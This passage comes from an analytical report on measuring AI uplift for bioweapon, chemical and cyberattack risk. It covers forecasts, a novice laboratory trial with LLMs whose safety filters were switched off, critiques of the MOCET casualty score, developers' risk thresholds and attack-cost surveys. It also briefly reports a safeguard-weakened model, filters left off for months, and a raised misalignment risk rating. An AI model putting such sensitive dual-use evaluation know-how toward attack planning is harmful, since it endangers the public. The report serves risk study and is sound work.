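The overall forecast also averages over every future the forecaster thinks possible, including those in which AI has the skill, so it is not a baseline for the risk without AI's help. Someone who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the skill cannot consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of gaining the skill in time, because 20% of 1.5% already makes up the whole 0.3%. If they give it a 10% chance, their risk without the skill must be about 0.17%, and the risk with the skill is about nine times as high, rather than five. GovAI's worm survey avoided this problem because its baseline assumed no further progress in AI.

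Estimating a causal effect requires changing AI's ability while holding everything else constant, as a randomised trial tries to do. A model built from separate parts, like Righetti's, simulates this by changing only the factors its author specifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this limitation of conditional forecasts. In a survey in May and June 2026, it asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. The institute wrote that comparing the scenarios would only "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. Because these forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress, readers are unlikely to mistake the difference for the effect of a single skill.

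### AI matches the virologists

The troubleshooting test in the 2025 study, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The median respondent thought AI would not match the best of the five teams until after 2030.

In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio released results showing that leading AI systems could already outperform virologists with PhDs. Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to compare AI with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. They also thought AI had probably met another of their conditions, namely strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

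When the study came out in July, TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The study can reasonably be read that way, because the respondents said what they would conclude from the result before they knew it, so they could not change their standard afterwards to make it less alarming. They had also underestimated AI's progress, which suggests that AI in 2028 will be more capable than they assumed.

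However, the respondents were judging a hypothetical AI system. If they thought it was at least five years away, they probably imagined one that could do much more than o3. The test was easier for AI than they expected, so passing it is weaker evidence that a system has the other abilities they imagined.

Their other answers suggest the same thing. The median expert gave a slightly higher risk if AI matched a team of virologists on a written test (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus (1.25%), though the second would be far more direct evidence of danger. The experts may have assumed that AI good enough for the first could also do the second, or treated the test result as a sign of very fast progress in general.

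The later survey is also hard to reconcile with a fivefold rise. The institute ran it after SecureBio had released its results, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The respondents were different, though, and some may not have known about the test. The institute told TIME it planned to ask the original group again, which would be a better check. On this evidence, the test result is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but the full fivefold increase would be justified only if o3 were as useful to an attacker as the system respondents had in mind.

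Developers still report results on the test. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks a new model among the best on what it calls "risk-relevant virology knowledge". The result covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that can be answered without looking at an image.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, directly tested how much AI helps in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including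 o3, with their safety filters switched off.

All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before learning which group they were in. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but almost no instructions. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard for success. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks involved in making a virus. The virus was harmless and is generally considered simpler to make than influenza.

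Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

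Five people in the internet group and four in the LLM group completed all three core tasks. Two more successes would have put the LLM group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial with success rates this low would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

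Other measures favoured the LLM group. Its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a small reduction in success to a large increase. Because they added this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

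The trial is more informative about the threshold in Righetti's epidemic model, a rise of ten percentage points in graduates' success. A standard calculation from the nine successes gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about ten points in favour of the internet group to seven in favour of the LLM group. So the LLMs of mid-2025 probably did not raise success by ten points under these conditions. Righetti had imagined a longer trial with a harder virus, so this trial is an imperfect test of the threshold.

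Righetti was also a senior author of the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design. The trial was also registered in advance, which would have made it hard to change the main measure unnoticed.

### Why the written test and the laboratory disagreed

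LLMs give beginners much more help with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the ratio is uncertain, but the lower end of its 95% interval is 2.63.

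The LLMs often did better alone than beginners did with their help, so the beginners were not getting all the help the LLMs could give. This may have happened in Active Site's laboratory too. Virologists wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment can help with troubleshooting. People who used LLMs more did not succeed more often at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check.

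The LLMs often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, the only one in which the LLM group had a lower success rate than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group became less confident that LLMs were helping them, while the internet group became more confident that LLMs would have helped.

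Righetti, in a post for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether trials like this understate or overstate how much AI helps in real life. An attacker could spend months learning to use LLMs well, others may build tools that make the same LLMs more useful, and newer LLMs may make fewer mistakes. But Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the results into one project. Those conditions made success easier for both groups, so the success rates are probably too high for a beginner working alone. It is less clear whether they widened or narrowed the difference between the groups.

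There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that found no statistically significant difference, but with ten participants it could have detected only a very large one. Both trials used beginners. Righetti thinks trials of how much AI helps expert teams are essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

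### Who predicted the result

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
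| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, but their advantage is uncertain because all the forecasts concern the same trial and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

The virologists' largest error was about how well beginners would do without AI. They expected LLMs to make success about 1.3 times as likely, which was closer to the result than the superforecasters' estimate of twice as likely. The virologists' lower estimate fits *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study in which many virologists doubted that general-purpose LLMs could help a beginner write a detailed experimental plan. The virologists, who had the most laboratory experience, may have overestimated beginners but not AI's relative effect.

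The respondents who best predicted the trial's results did not have very different views of epidemic risk from the full group. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 most accurate respondents, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, using twelve questions that the trial had resolved. Their median risk forecast for 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, and they still disagreed widely.

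### How the trial changed the risk forecasts

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Parry and colleagues count 26 who lowered their estimates of epidemic risk, 30 who made no change and nine who raised theirs, yet they write that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

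The answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus, but respondents may also have moved towards the group's median because they could see it. The survey cannot separate the two effects because everyone saw both the results and the forecasts.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer LLMs. Their median risk forecast was 0.3% if LLMs made no difference, 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The last figure is close to the 1.25% that a different group forecast in the earlier study for AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

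A fivefold rise in beginners' success therefore corresponds to only about a doubling of risk. Both answers are roughly consistent with a third of the risk rising in proportion to beginners' success and the rest staying the same. This is plausible because the risk from skilled attackers and laboratory accidents does not depend on what beginners can do. Similarly, in Righetti's model, an elevenfold rise in graduates' laboratory success only triples the risk.

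After learning the results, the forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. There is little reason to trust these forecasts, which could be too high or too low. Forecasters had earlier expected AI to reach its score on the virology test years later than it did, and this group had greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

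Repeating the trial is affordable. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. The trial also took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test the models released in between.

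A trial of the same size could detect a jump to 25%, but it would probably miss the gradual rise that the forecasters expect. If the internet group's success rate were again 6.6%, researchers would need more than 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. They could learn more from fewer people by measuring how far each person gets, since many more people complete the early steps than all three tasks.

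## Scoring a language model's answers in expected casualties

Kim and Potluri's Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) score estimates how many casualties to expect when someone tries to make a weapon by following an LLM's written answers. They calculate it from the answers alone, without human participants. They presented it as a poster at the *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*.

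The expected-casualties score was designed so that a computer could apply it to open-ended answers and the public could compare it with familiar figures, such as road deaths. Casualties are easier to grasp than a benchmark score, but comparing them with familiar figures is useful only if the score reflects what would happen if a person followed the model's instructions.

### How an answer becomes a number of casualties

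Kim and Potluri divide an attack into research, getting materials, building the weapon and using it. MOCET covers only the building stage, which they consider the main bottleneck. The calculation has four parts:

1. They break the LLM's instructions into steps.
2. For each step, they find the 20 benchmark questions closest to it in meaning, using a separate language model that converts text into numbers. The share of those questions that the LLM answered correctly becomes the probability that the step works.
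3. They multiply the step probabilities to get the probability that the instructions as a whole work.
4. They multiply the result by the average number of casualties, meaning deaths plus injuries, in past attacks with the same agent.

The case study uses Llama-3-8B, a small LLM that anyone can download, in a version that other developers had modified to weaken its safeguards.

| | Sarin | Anthrax |
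|---|---|---|
| Probability that the instructions work | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Average casualties per past attack | 2,315 | 49.6 |
| MOCET score (casualties per attempt) | 18.94 | 0.58 |
| Yearly figure | 568 | 17.5 |

MOCET's Monte Carlo simulation repeats the same attempt many times, with each step succeeding or failing at random, and averages the casualties. With enough repetitions, that average is the product of the first two rows of the table, so the simulation gives no information beyond that product. It also gives no range, because every input is a single number. Kim and Potluri say readers should treat the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

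Sarin scores about 33 times higher than anthrax even though its instructions are less likely to work. The whole difference comes from the average casualties of past attacks, which for sarin is based on five events since 1975 with more than 1,875 deaths. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed about 20 people in its two sarin attacks, so most of those deaths probably come from attacks by governments. A beginner following an LLM's instructions would have far fewer resources than a government.

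Records of non-state attacks suggest a much lower average. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database with 214 cases in which a plot led to the use of a chemical agent. Only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Many of those agents were presumably less deadly than sarin, but 2,315 still looks far too high for a typical attempt.

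### Where the multiplier of 30 comes from

Both yearly figures are 30 times the score. Kim and Potluri describe 30 as the number of mass murders in 2017 and cite the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2016 and 2017* (2018). But the FBI counted 30 active shooter incidents that year, in which someone with a gun was killing or trying to kill people in a populated area. Only 20 of the 50 incidents in 2016 and 2017 met the federal definition of a mass killing, which requires at least three deaths. Using that average of ten a year instead of 30 would cut the yearly figure for sarin from 568 to 189.

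The count also changes a lot from year to year. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *FBI* (2025), active shooter incidents fell from 48 in 2023 to 24 in 2024, and mass killings fell from 15 to 3. WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026) gives 34 active shooter incidents for 2025. Depending on the year and the definition, the yearly figure for sarin could range from 57 to 909.

Even a better count of shootings would not show how many people try to make a chemical or biological weapon. Multiplying by 30 assumes that as many people attempt a sarin attack each year as carry out active shootings, and that all of them rely on this LLM. The anthrax figure assumes another 30 people. Kim and Potluri offer no evidence for either number, and Righetti found only 13 recorded biological plots in about three decades.

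The paper's table of past attacks provides a rough check on its yearly casualty figure. The table lists about 11,600 sarin casualties since 1975, or some 230 a year, including any caused by governments. The paper's figure is more than twice as high, even though it is meant for a population such as that of the United States.

Kim and Potluri also suggest comparing the score with the average of 18.86 casualties per shooting incident. This is almost identical to sarin's 18.94, but the match is a coincidence of the years they chose. The shooting average comes from the same FBI report, and 547 of the 943 casualties in it come from one attack in Las Vegas. Without that attack the average is about 8, and the 2024 figures give an average of about 4.

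### The comparison with human raters

Two people with PhD-level training independently rated how likely the same instructions were to work. For sarin they gave 0.5%, close to MOCET's 0.82%. For anthrax they gave 16.5%, 14 times MOCET's 1.18%.

Kim and Potluri write that these results "indirectly provide further validation of the methodology" while also showing the limits of its assumptions. The support for the method is very weak. One of the two estimates is off by more than the order of magnitude that Kim and Potluri allow for. Both methods rate the anthrax instructions as more likely to work, but with only two sets to compare, they would agree on the order half the time by chance.

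The choice of method also changes the conclusion. With the human ratings, anthrax would score 8.2 and sarin 11.6, so the two would look about equally dangerous. The yearly figure for anthrax would rise from 17.5 to about 246.

Closer agreement between MOCET and the raters would also have been weak evidence that the scores were accurate. Both judged the text of the answers, and nobody tested whether a person could carry out the instructions, so both could have missed the same practical difficulties.

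### Why a good answer is not a success rate

Before the case study, Kim and Potluri tested their method for estimating step probabilities on general and scientific benchmarks. The method gave higher probabilities to questions that the LLM answered correctly than to those it answered incorrectly, which is evidence that it can predict exam results. MOCET then uses the predicted exam result as the chance that a person succeeds at a practical task.

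One of the benchmarks is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that it tests only textbook-style hazardous knowledge. Someone can follow a correct instruction and still fail because they lack manual skill. Hong and colleagues concluded from their trial with beginners that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate an LLM's effect on laboratory work.

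The error is likely to grow as LLMs improve. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and the LLM gets 62% of the related benchmark questions right. The calculated probability of success is then 0.62¹⁰, or 0.84%, close to the sarin result. If the LLM got 95% right, the calculated probability would be 60% and the score almost 1,400 casualties per attempt, even if beginners succeeded no more often with its help than without it.

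The score also depends on the number of steps in the answer. If each step has a 70% chance of success, a five-step answer has a 17% chance of working and a ten-step answer has a 3% chance. An LLM that explains a procedure in more detail can therefore get a lower score than one that leaves steps out. Kim and Potluri argue that MOCET is reliable for assessing safety measures because the score always rises as the underlying risk rises. This is true when the step probabilities rise, but not when two LLMs divide the same task into steps differently.

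They also calculate that a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%. This applies when some steps are above the average and others below it, so that the differences mostly cancel. If every probability is 10% too high, the score for a ten-step answer is about 2.6 times what it should be.

Some of the assumptions push the score down. MOCET assumes that the person cannot check facts, ask follow-up questions or choose the best of several answers. It also allows only one try at each step, although someone with a 50% chance per try would succeed 87.5% of the time given three independent tries. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that a similar method used in testing AI agents, multiplying the success rates for separate stages, can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. It is therefore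 hard to say whether a given MOCET score is too high or too low.

Trying out some of the text connects it with practice more directly. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers scored written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, with anything below 5 lacking an essential component. They then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. In a separate comparison, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. People who can write a feasible protocol might still be unable to carry it out.

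SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls the link between test performance and potential harm "poorly understood", but defends tests as cheap, repeatable and able to rule out some dangers. It suggests using records from laboratory trials to find which test results correlate with real success. MOCET could then use measured success rates instead of test scores. This would take several trials with different LLMs, since a single trial cannot show how success changes as test scores rise.

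### What the same person could do without AI

MOCET does not subtract a baseline, the small chance that someone might have of making a weapon with a search engine or library books instead of an LLM. If that baseline were 0.7% for sarin, the LLM would raise the chance of success by only 0.12 percentage points, to 0.82%, and the marginal risk would be about 3 casualties per attempt instead of 19. If the baseline were 1%, relying on the LLM would make the attempt less likely to succeed.

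Kim and Potluri nevertheless conclude from the non-zero scores that such LLMs can "meaningfully lower barriers to access for malicious actors". Instructions copied from a book would also get a score above zero. To show that the LLM lowers a barrier, they would also have to score what people can find without it.

They also conclude that weaker safeguards had "dangerously unlocked" the LLM's potential for misuse. The modified version did slightly worse than the original on ordinary benchmarks, which they take as a sign that benchmarks miss this kind of danger. They may well be right, but they give MOCET scores only for the modified version, so their results do not show how much difference the safeguards made.

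### Comparing attack plans with and without AI

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the outside evaluator Nemesys Insights, base their method on the comparison that MOCET lacks. Their threshold exceedance framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons specifies in advance who takes part in a study, what kinds of attack they plan and how much AI must improve the plans to count as "material uplift".

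They tested the method with 527 participants and an AI system that Amazon had not yet released, probably Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study but reports nearly 800 participants. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan as a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, and nobody carried out any part of it.

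One group wrote plans with only the internet, and another had the AI from the start. A third wrote a plan with the internet on one day and revised it with the AI on another. This gives two comparisons, one for writing a plan from scratch and one for improving an existing one. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

AI provides material uplift if the improvement in at least one rating meets two conditions in both comparisons. It must be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of ratings, since some would improve by chance. It must also be at least 10% of the rating's range, or ten percentage points for a probability.

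Requiring both comparisons is sensible because some of the improvement in the revision comparison may come from extra time. The people who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised without AI.

The table shows which domains met the standard and the experts' average ratings for plans made or revised with AI. The ratings are the estimated chance of causing at least 100 casualties in the first three domains, and of obtaining and smuggling the material in the nuclear scenario. The last column shows a separate reliability threshold that Gupta and colleagues derived from past cases.

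| Domain | Material uplift | Technical experts | Experts on terrorism and crime | Reliability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological | No | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | Yes | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | No | 8% | 14% | 17% |

After the radiological result, Amazon trained the system further and strengthened its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the system no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

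A positive result in this framework means that people with AI wrote plans that experts rated higher, by a margin too large to attribute to chance and big enough to matter on the rating scale. Estimating harm in expected casualties would also require the number of people who would attempt an attack and the harm each success would do, and Gupta and colleagues estimate neither. The ratings in the table are probabilities that assume someone has already decided to carry out the plan.

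AI can add substantial risk even when the result is negative, because a small increase in a low chance of success can multiply the risk without reaching ten percentage points. If AI raised the chance that a biological plan causes mass casualties from 1% to 3%, expected harm would triple, but the increase would be too small to pass the test. AI could still pass on another rating, such as accuracy.

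The ratings are also uncertain. Technical experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of releasing the agent and the same chance of causing at least 100 casualties, as if every release would cause that many. In the database that Gupta and colleagues use, about one release in twenty caused 100 or more. The scenario involved a crowded event, which explains some of the difference but probably not all.

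The two panels' mass-casualty ratings for biological plans differed more than sevenfold. Gupta and colleagues compare the lower rating, 2.6%, with the reliability threshold, so these plans fall below it. The average of the two panels' ratings is about 11%, well above the threshold. Technical experts are probably better judges of whether a biological weapon would work, but always taking the lower rating is the least cautious way to handle a disagreement about safety.

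## Thresholds and estimates from AI developers and governments

Amazon's ten-point rule limits how much an AI system may improve an attack plan, while some other developers put numbers on the harm itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. GovAI treats the dollar level as $100 billion, although "hundreds" literally means at least $200 billion.

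A year later, OpenAI set a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It did not replace the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The 2017 NotPetya worm cost roughly $10 billion, ten times the lower dollar threshold but at most a twentieth of the higher one. Even GovAI's worst-case worm, at around $100 billion, would not reach the higher dollar threshold.

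### Numbers in developers' rules on cyberattacks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed developers' cyber thresholds. Most thresholds were stated only in words, but the researchers found some numbers in four companies' frameworks.

| Company | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | At least 10 times | Fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure |
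| Magic | 3 months and $1 million of computing | Resources that would give a talented computer science undergraduate a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure |
| Meta | One month or more | Time a team of human experts would need to find a flaw that the AI can find and exploit |
| OpenAI (2023 draft) | More than 2 times | Rise in an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks |
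| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |

OpenAI later dropped its productivity threshold, and the Berkeley researchers do not know why. xAI's number measures harm, while the others measure how much AI helps an attacker. Of these, Magic's tenfold fall in cost is probably the most useful to a modeller, who could ask experts how many more attacks would follow.

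None of these numbers comes with a probability. If an AI system creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that does $300 billion in damage, the expected damage is $300 million a year. Such an attack would clearly be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which does not specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is too high.

The Berkeley researchers also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which each company can interpret as it likes, and to baselines that move. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, compares a new AI system with other publicly available tools. If a developer accepted a 20% increase in risk over the previous system with each release, risk would be about two and a half times as high after five releases. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons avoid this problem by comparing AI with the tools available in 2021.

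### Estimates in words

In its 2026 framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control over AI. It expresses the results as tiers, none of which has a probability or a dollar value. An AI system reaches the second of three cyber tiers if it substantially helps small organisations by removing obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a system whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it does not define those levels numerically.

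OpenAI has sometimes treated a system as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot learn from it how likely harm is. The framework is a public summary written for the EU code, so OpenAI may have more detailed estimates that it has not released.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and for outside experts to review them. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web considered it more serious that Anthropic had run those chats without the filters, which were off for eleven months. A risk model that assumed that safeguards worked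 for every user would have missed those chats, so such disclosures are useful to modellers even without an estimate of the harm.

The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* describes Anthropic's report as modelling misalignment more formally than chemical and biological weapons or automated AI research, though outsiders have published detailed estimates for biological misuse.

Anthropic uses two qualitative thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower one, CB-1, meaning the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, meaning it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

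The word "meaningfully" could cover quite different levels of risk. AI that raised science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 2% could count as meaningful help, and so could AI that raised it to 11%. In Righetti's model, if nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.18% with the smaller rise and 0.47% with the larger one. The model covers only lone attackers and very small groups, but Anthropic is also worried about well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks an earlier system, Mythos 5, could significantly help them if it had no safeguards.

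An AI system reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This sounds more like a calculation, but the threshold includes no figure for "severe".

No AI developer appears to have published a probability of harm or an expected loss for a model it has released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why developers prefer capability thresholds. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds would measure the right thing more directly, but thinks that future risks are too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably and that capabilities are easier to test.

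This is a good reason to distrust a precise risk estimate. But Righetti's defence of putting numbers on terrorism also applies here, because a developer that calls a capability dangerous is already relying on assumptions that an estimate would make explicit.

### The industry's advice on cyber risk models

The Forum's members do not publish full risk models, but the Forum advises them on how to build the early parts of one. It recommends that developers start with the worst plausible outcomes, drawing on past attacks such as NotPetya. For each scenario, developers should specify the attacker, the weakness exploited, the methods and the estimated impact, then work out which steps limit attackers and where AI would help them. The Forum also recommends stating assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, considering which tests are relevant to each scenario, and revising the scenarios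 as attackers change their methods.

This is close to the start of SaferAI's six-step method, but the Frontier Model Forum does not ask for the number of attackers or the probability that they succeed. It lists how test results translate into risk as an open question, which SaferAI addressed by asking experts for estimates. Common risk thresholds for cyberattacks are also still a goal of the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

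The Berkeley researchers warn that developers who concentrate on extreme and novel attacks could miss a gradual increase in ordinary ones. The Forum asks a related question, whether to measure the combined effect of helping many beginners or the help AI gives to one attacker planning something very large. A model of expected harm can include both. A thousand extra attacks that each do $100,000 in damage add as much to the total as one extra attack that does $100 million. A threshold based only on whether AI can defeat a well-defended target would miss the thousand small attacks.

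### Google DeepMind's estimates of what attacks cost

Google DeepMind researchers Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) came closer to a risk model in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* by asking how AI changes an attacker's costs. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries. The attempts included researching known software flaws, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails and adding encryption to malware.

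The listed AI misuse dataset covers how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini. It is good evidence of what those groups wanted help with, but it does not show whether the help worked. It also leaves out groups that Google had not identified or that used another company's AI.

Combining these records with data on ordinary breaches, Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven common types of attack:

- phishing, meaning deceptive messages that trick people into giving up information or access
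- malware
- flooding a service with traffic
- intercepting communications
- inserting commands into a website's database
- planting malicious code in web pages
- exploiting previously unknown software flaws

They divided each type into the same seven stages, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's final goal.

Rodriguez and colleagues mainly argue that some stages of a cyberattack take so much time, money or skill that only well-resourced groups can carry out advanced attacks, and that AI is most dangerous where it greatly reduces what one of these stages requires. They suggest that developers could track the price of a basket of cyberattacks as AI improves, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

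To find the expensive stages of an attack, ten Google security experts estimated the cost of repeating thirteen major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and NotPetya. They assumed a Google cyber expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues valued the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

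| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Preparing malware and other tools | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivering them to the target | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installing malware | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

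Rodriguez and colleagues describe these shares as averages over the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck. But several are below 10%, which would be impossible for such an average, and all seven add up to about 100%. They are more likely to be averages over all thirteen attacks. One attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, also distorts the last row. Without it, the average cost of achieving the final goal falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

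The shares illustrate the bottleneck argument. If AI cut the cost of preparing tools by 90%, the total cost of an average attack would fall by about a third, whereas making malware installation free would reduce it by only 3%. But the survey measured costs for skilled professionals, and a beginner may be unable to complete some stages at any price. GovAI's argument about elite exploits concerns this kind of barrier, and an average cost for Google's staff cannot show how many people it keeps out.

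### Why the Google DeepMind framework stops short of expected harm

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11: both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium and one of the 12 hard. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting software flaws, with about 6%. It often made small errors in commands or kept trying generic approaches that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and easier to repeat.

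These results are now out of date because, about a year later, Claude Mythos excelled at writing exploits, the kind of work at which Gemini had been weakest. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored modestly higher on Anthropic's cyber tests. The survey of costs without AI help is less dated because it didn't depend on what AI could do.

The last step of the framework is a "cost differential score", a measure of how much an AI system could lower attackers' costs. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chart of where costs might fall, but they do not report a score in dollars or as a percentage. A score would be hard to derive from their test results, because an AI that solves 30% of malware challenges might save an attacker 30% of the work, or almost none if a skilled person has to check everything it writes.

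A risk model needs more than a reliable estimate of an attack's cost. If an attack became a third cheaper, the number of attacks might barely change, because many criminal groups are deterred more by the police than by a lack of money. The number might also double, if many groups had been just short of the money they needed. The framework includes no estimates of how the number of attacks would change, how many of the extra attacks would succeed, or how much damage they would do. Rodriguez and colleagues mainly wanted to help defenders decide which stages of an attack to guard against first, and relative costs may be enough for that.

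### What governments ask for

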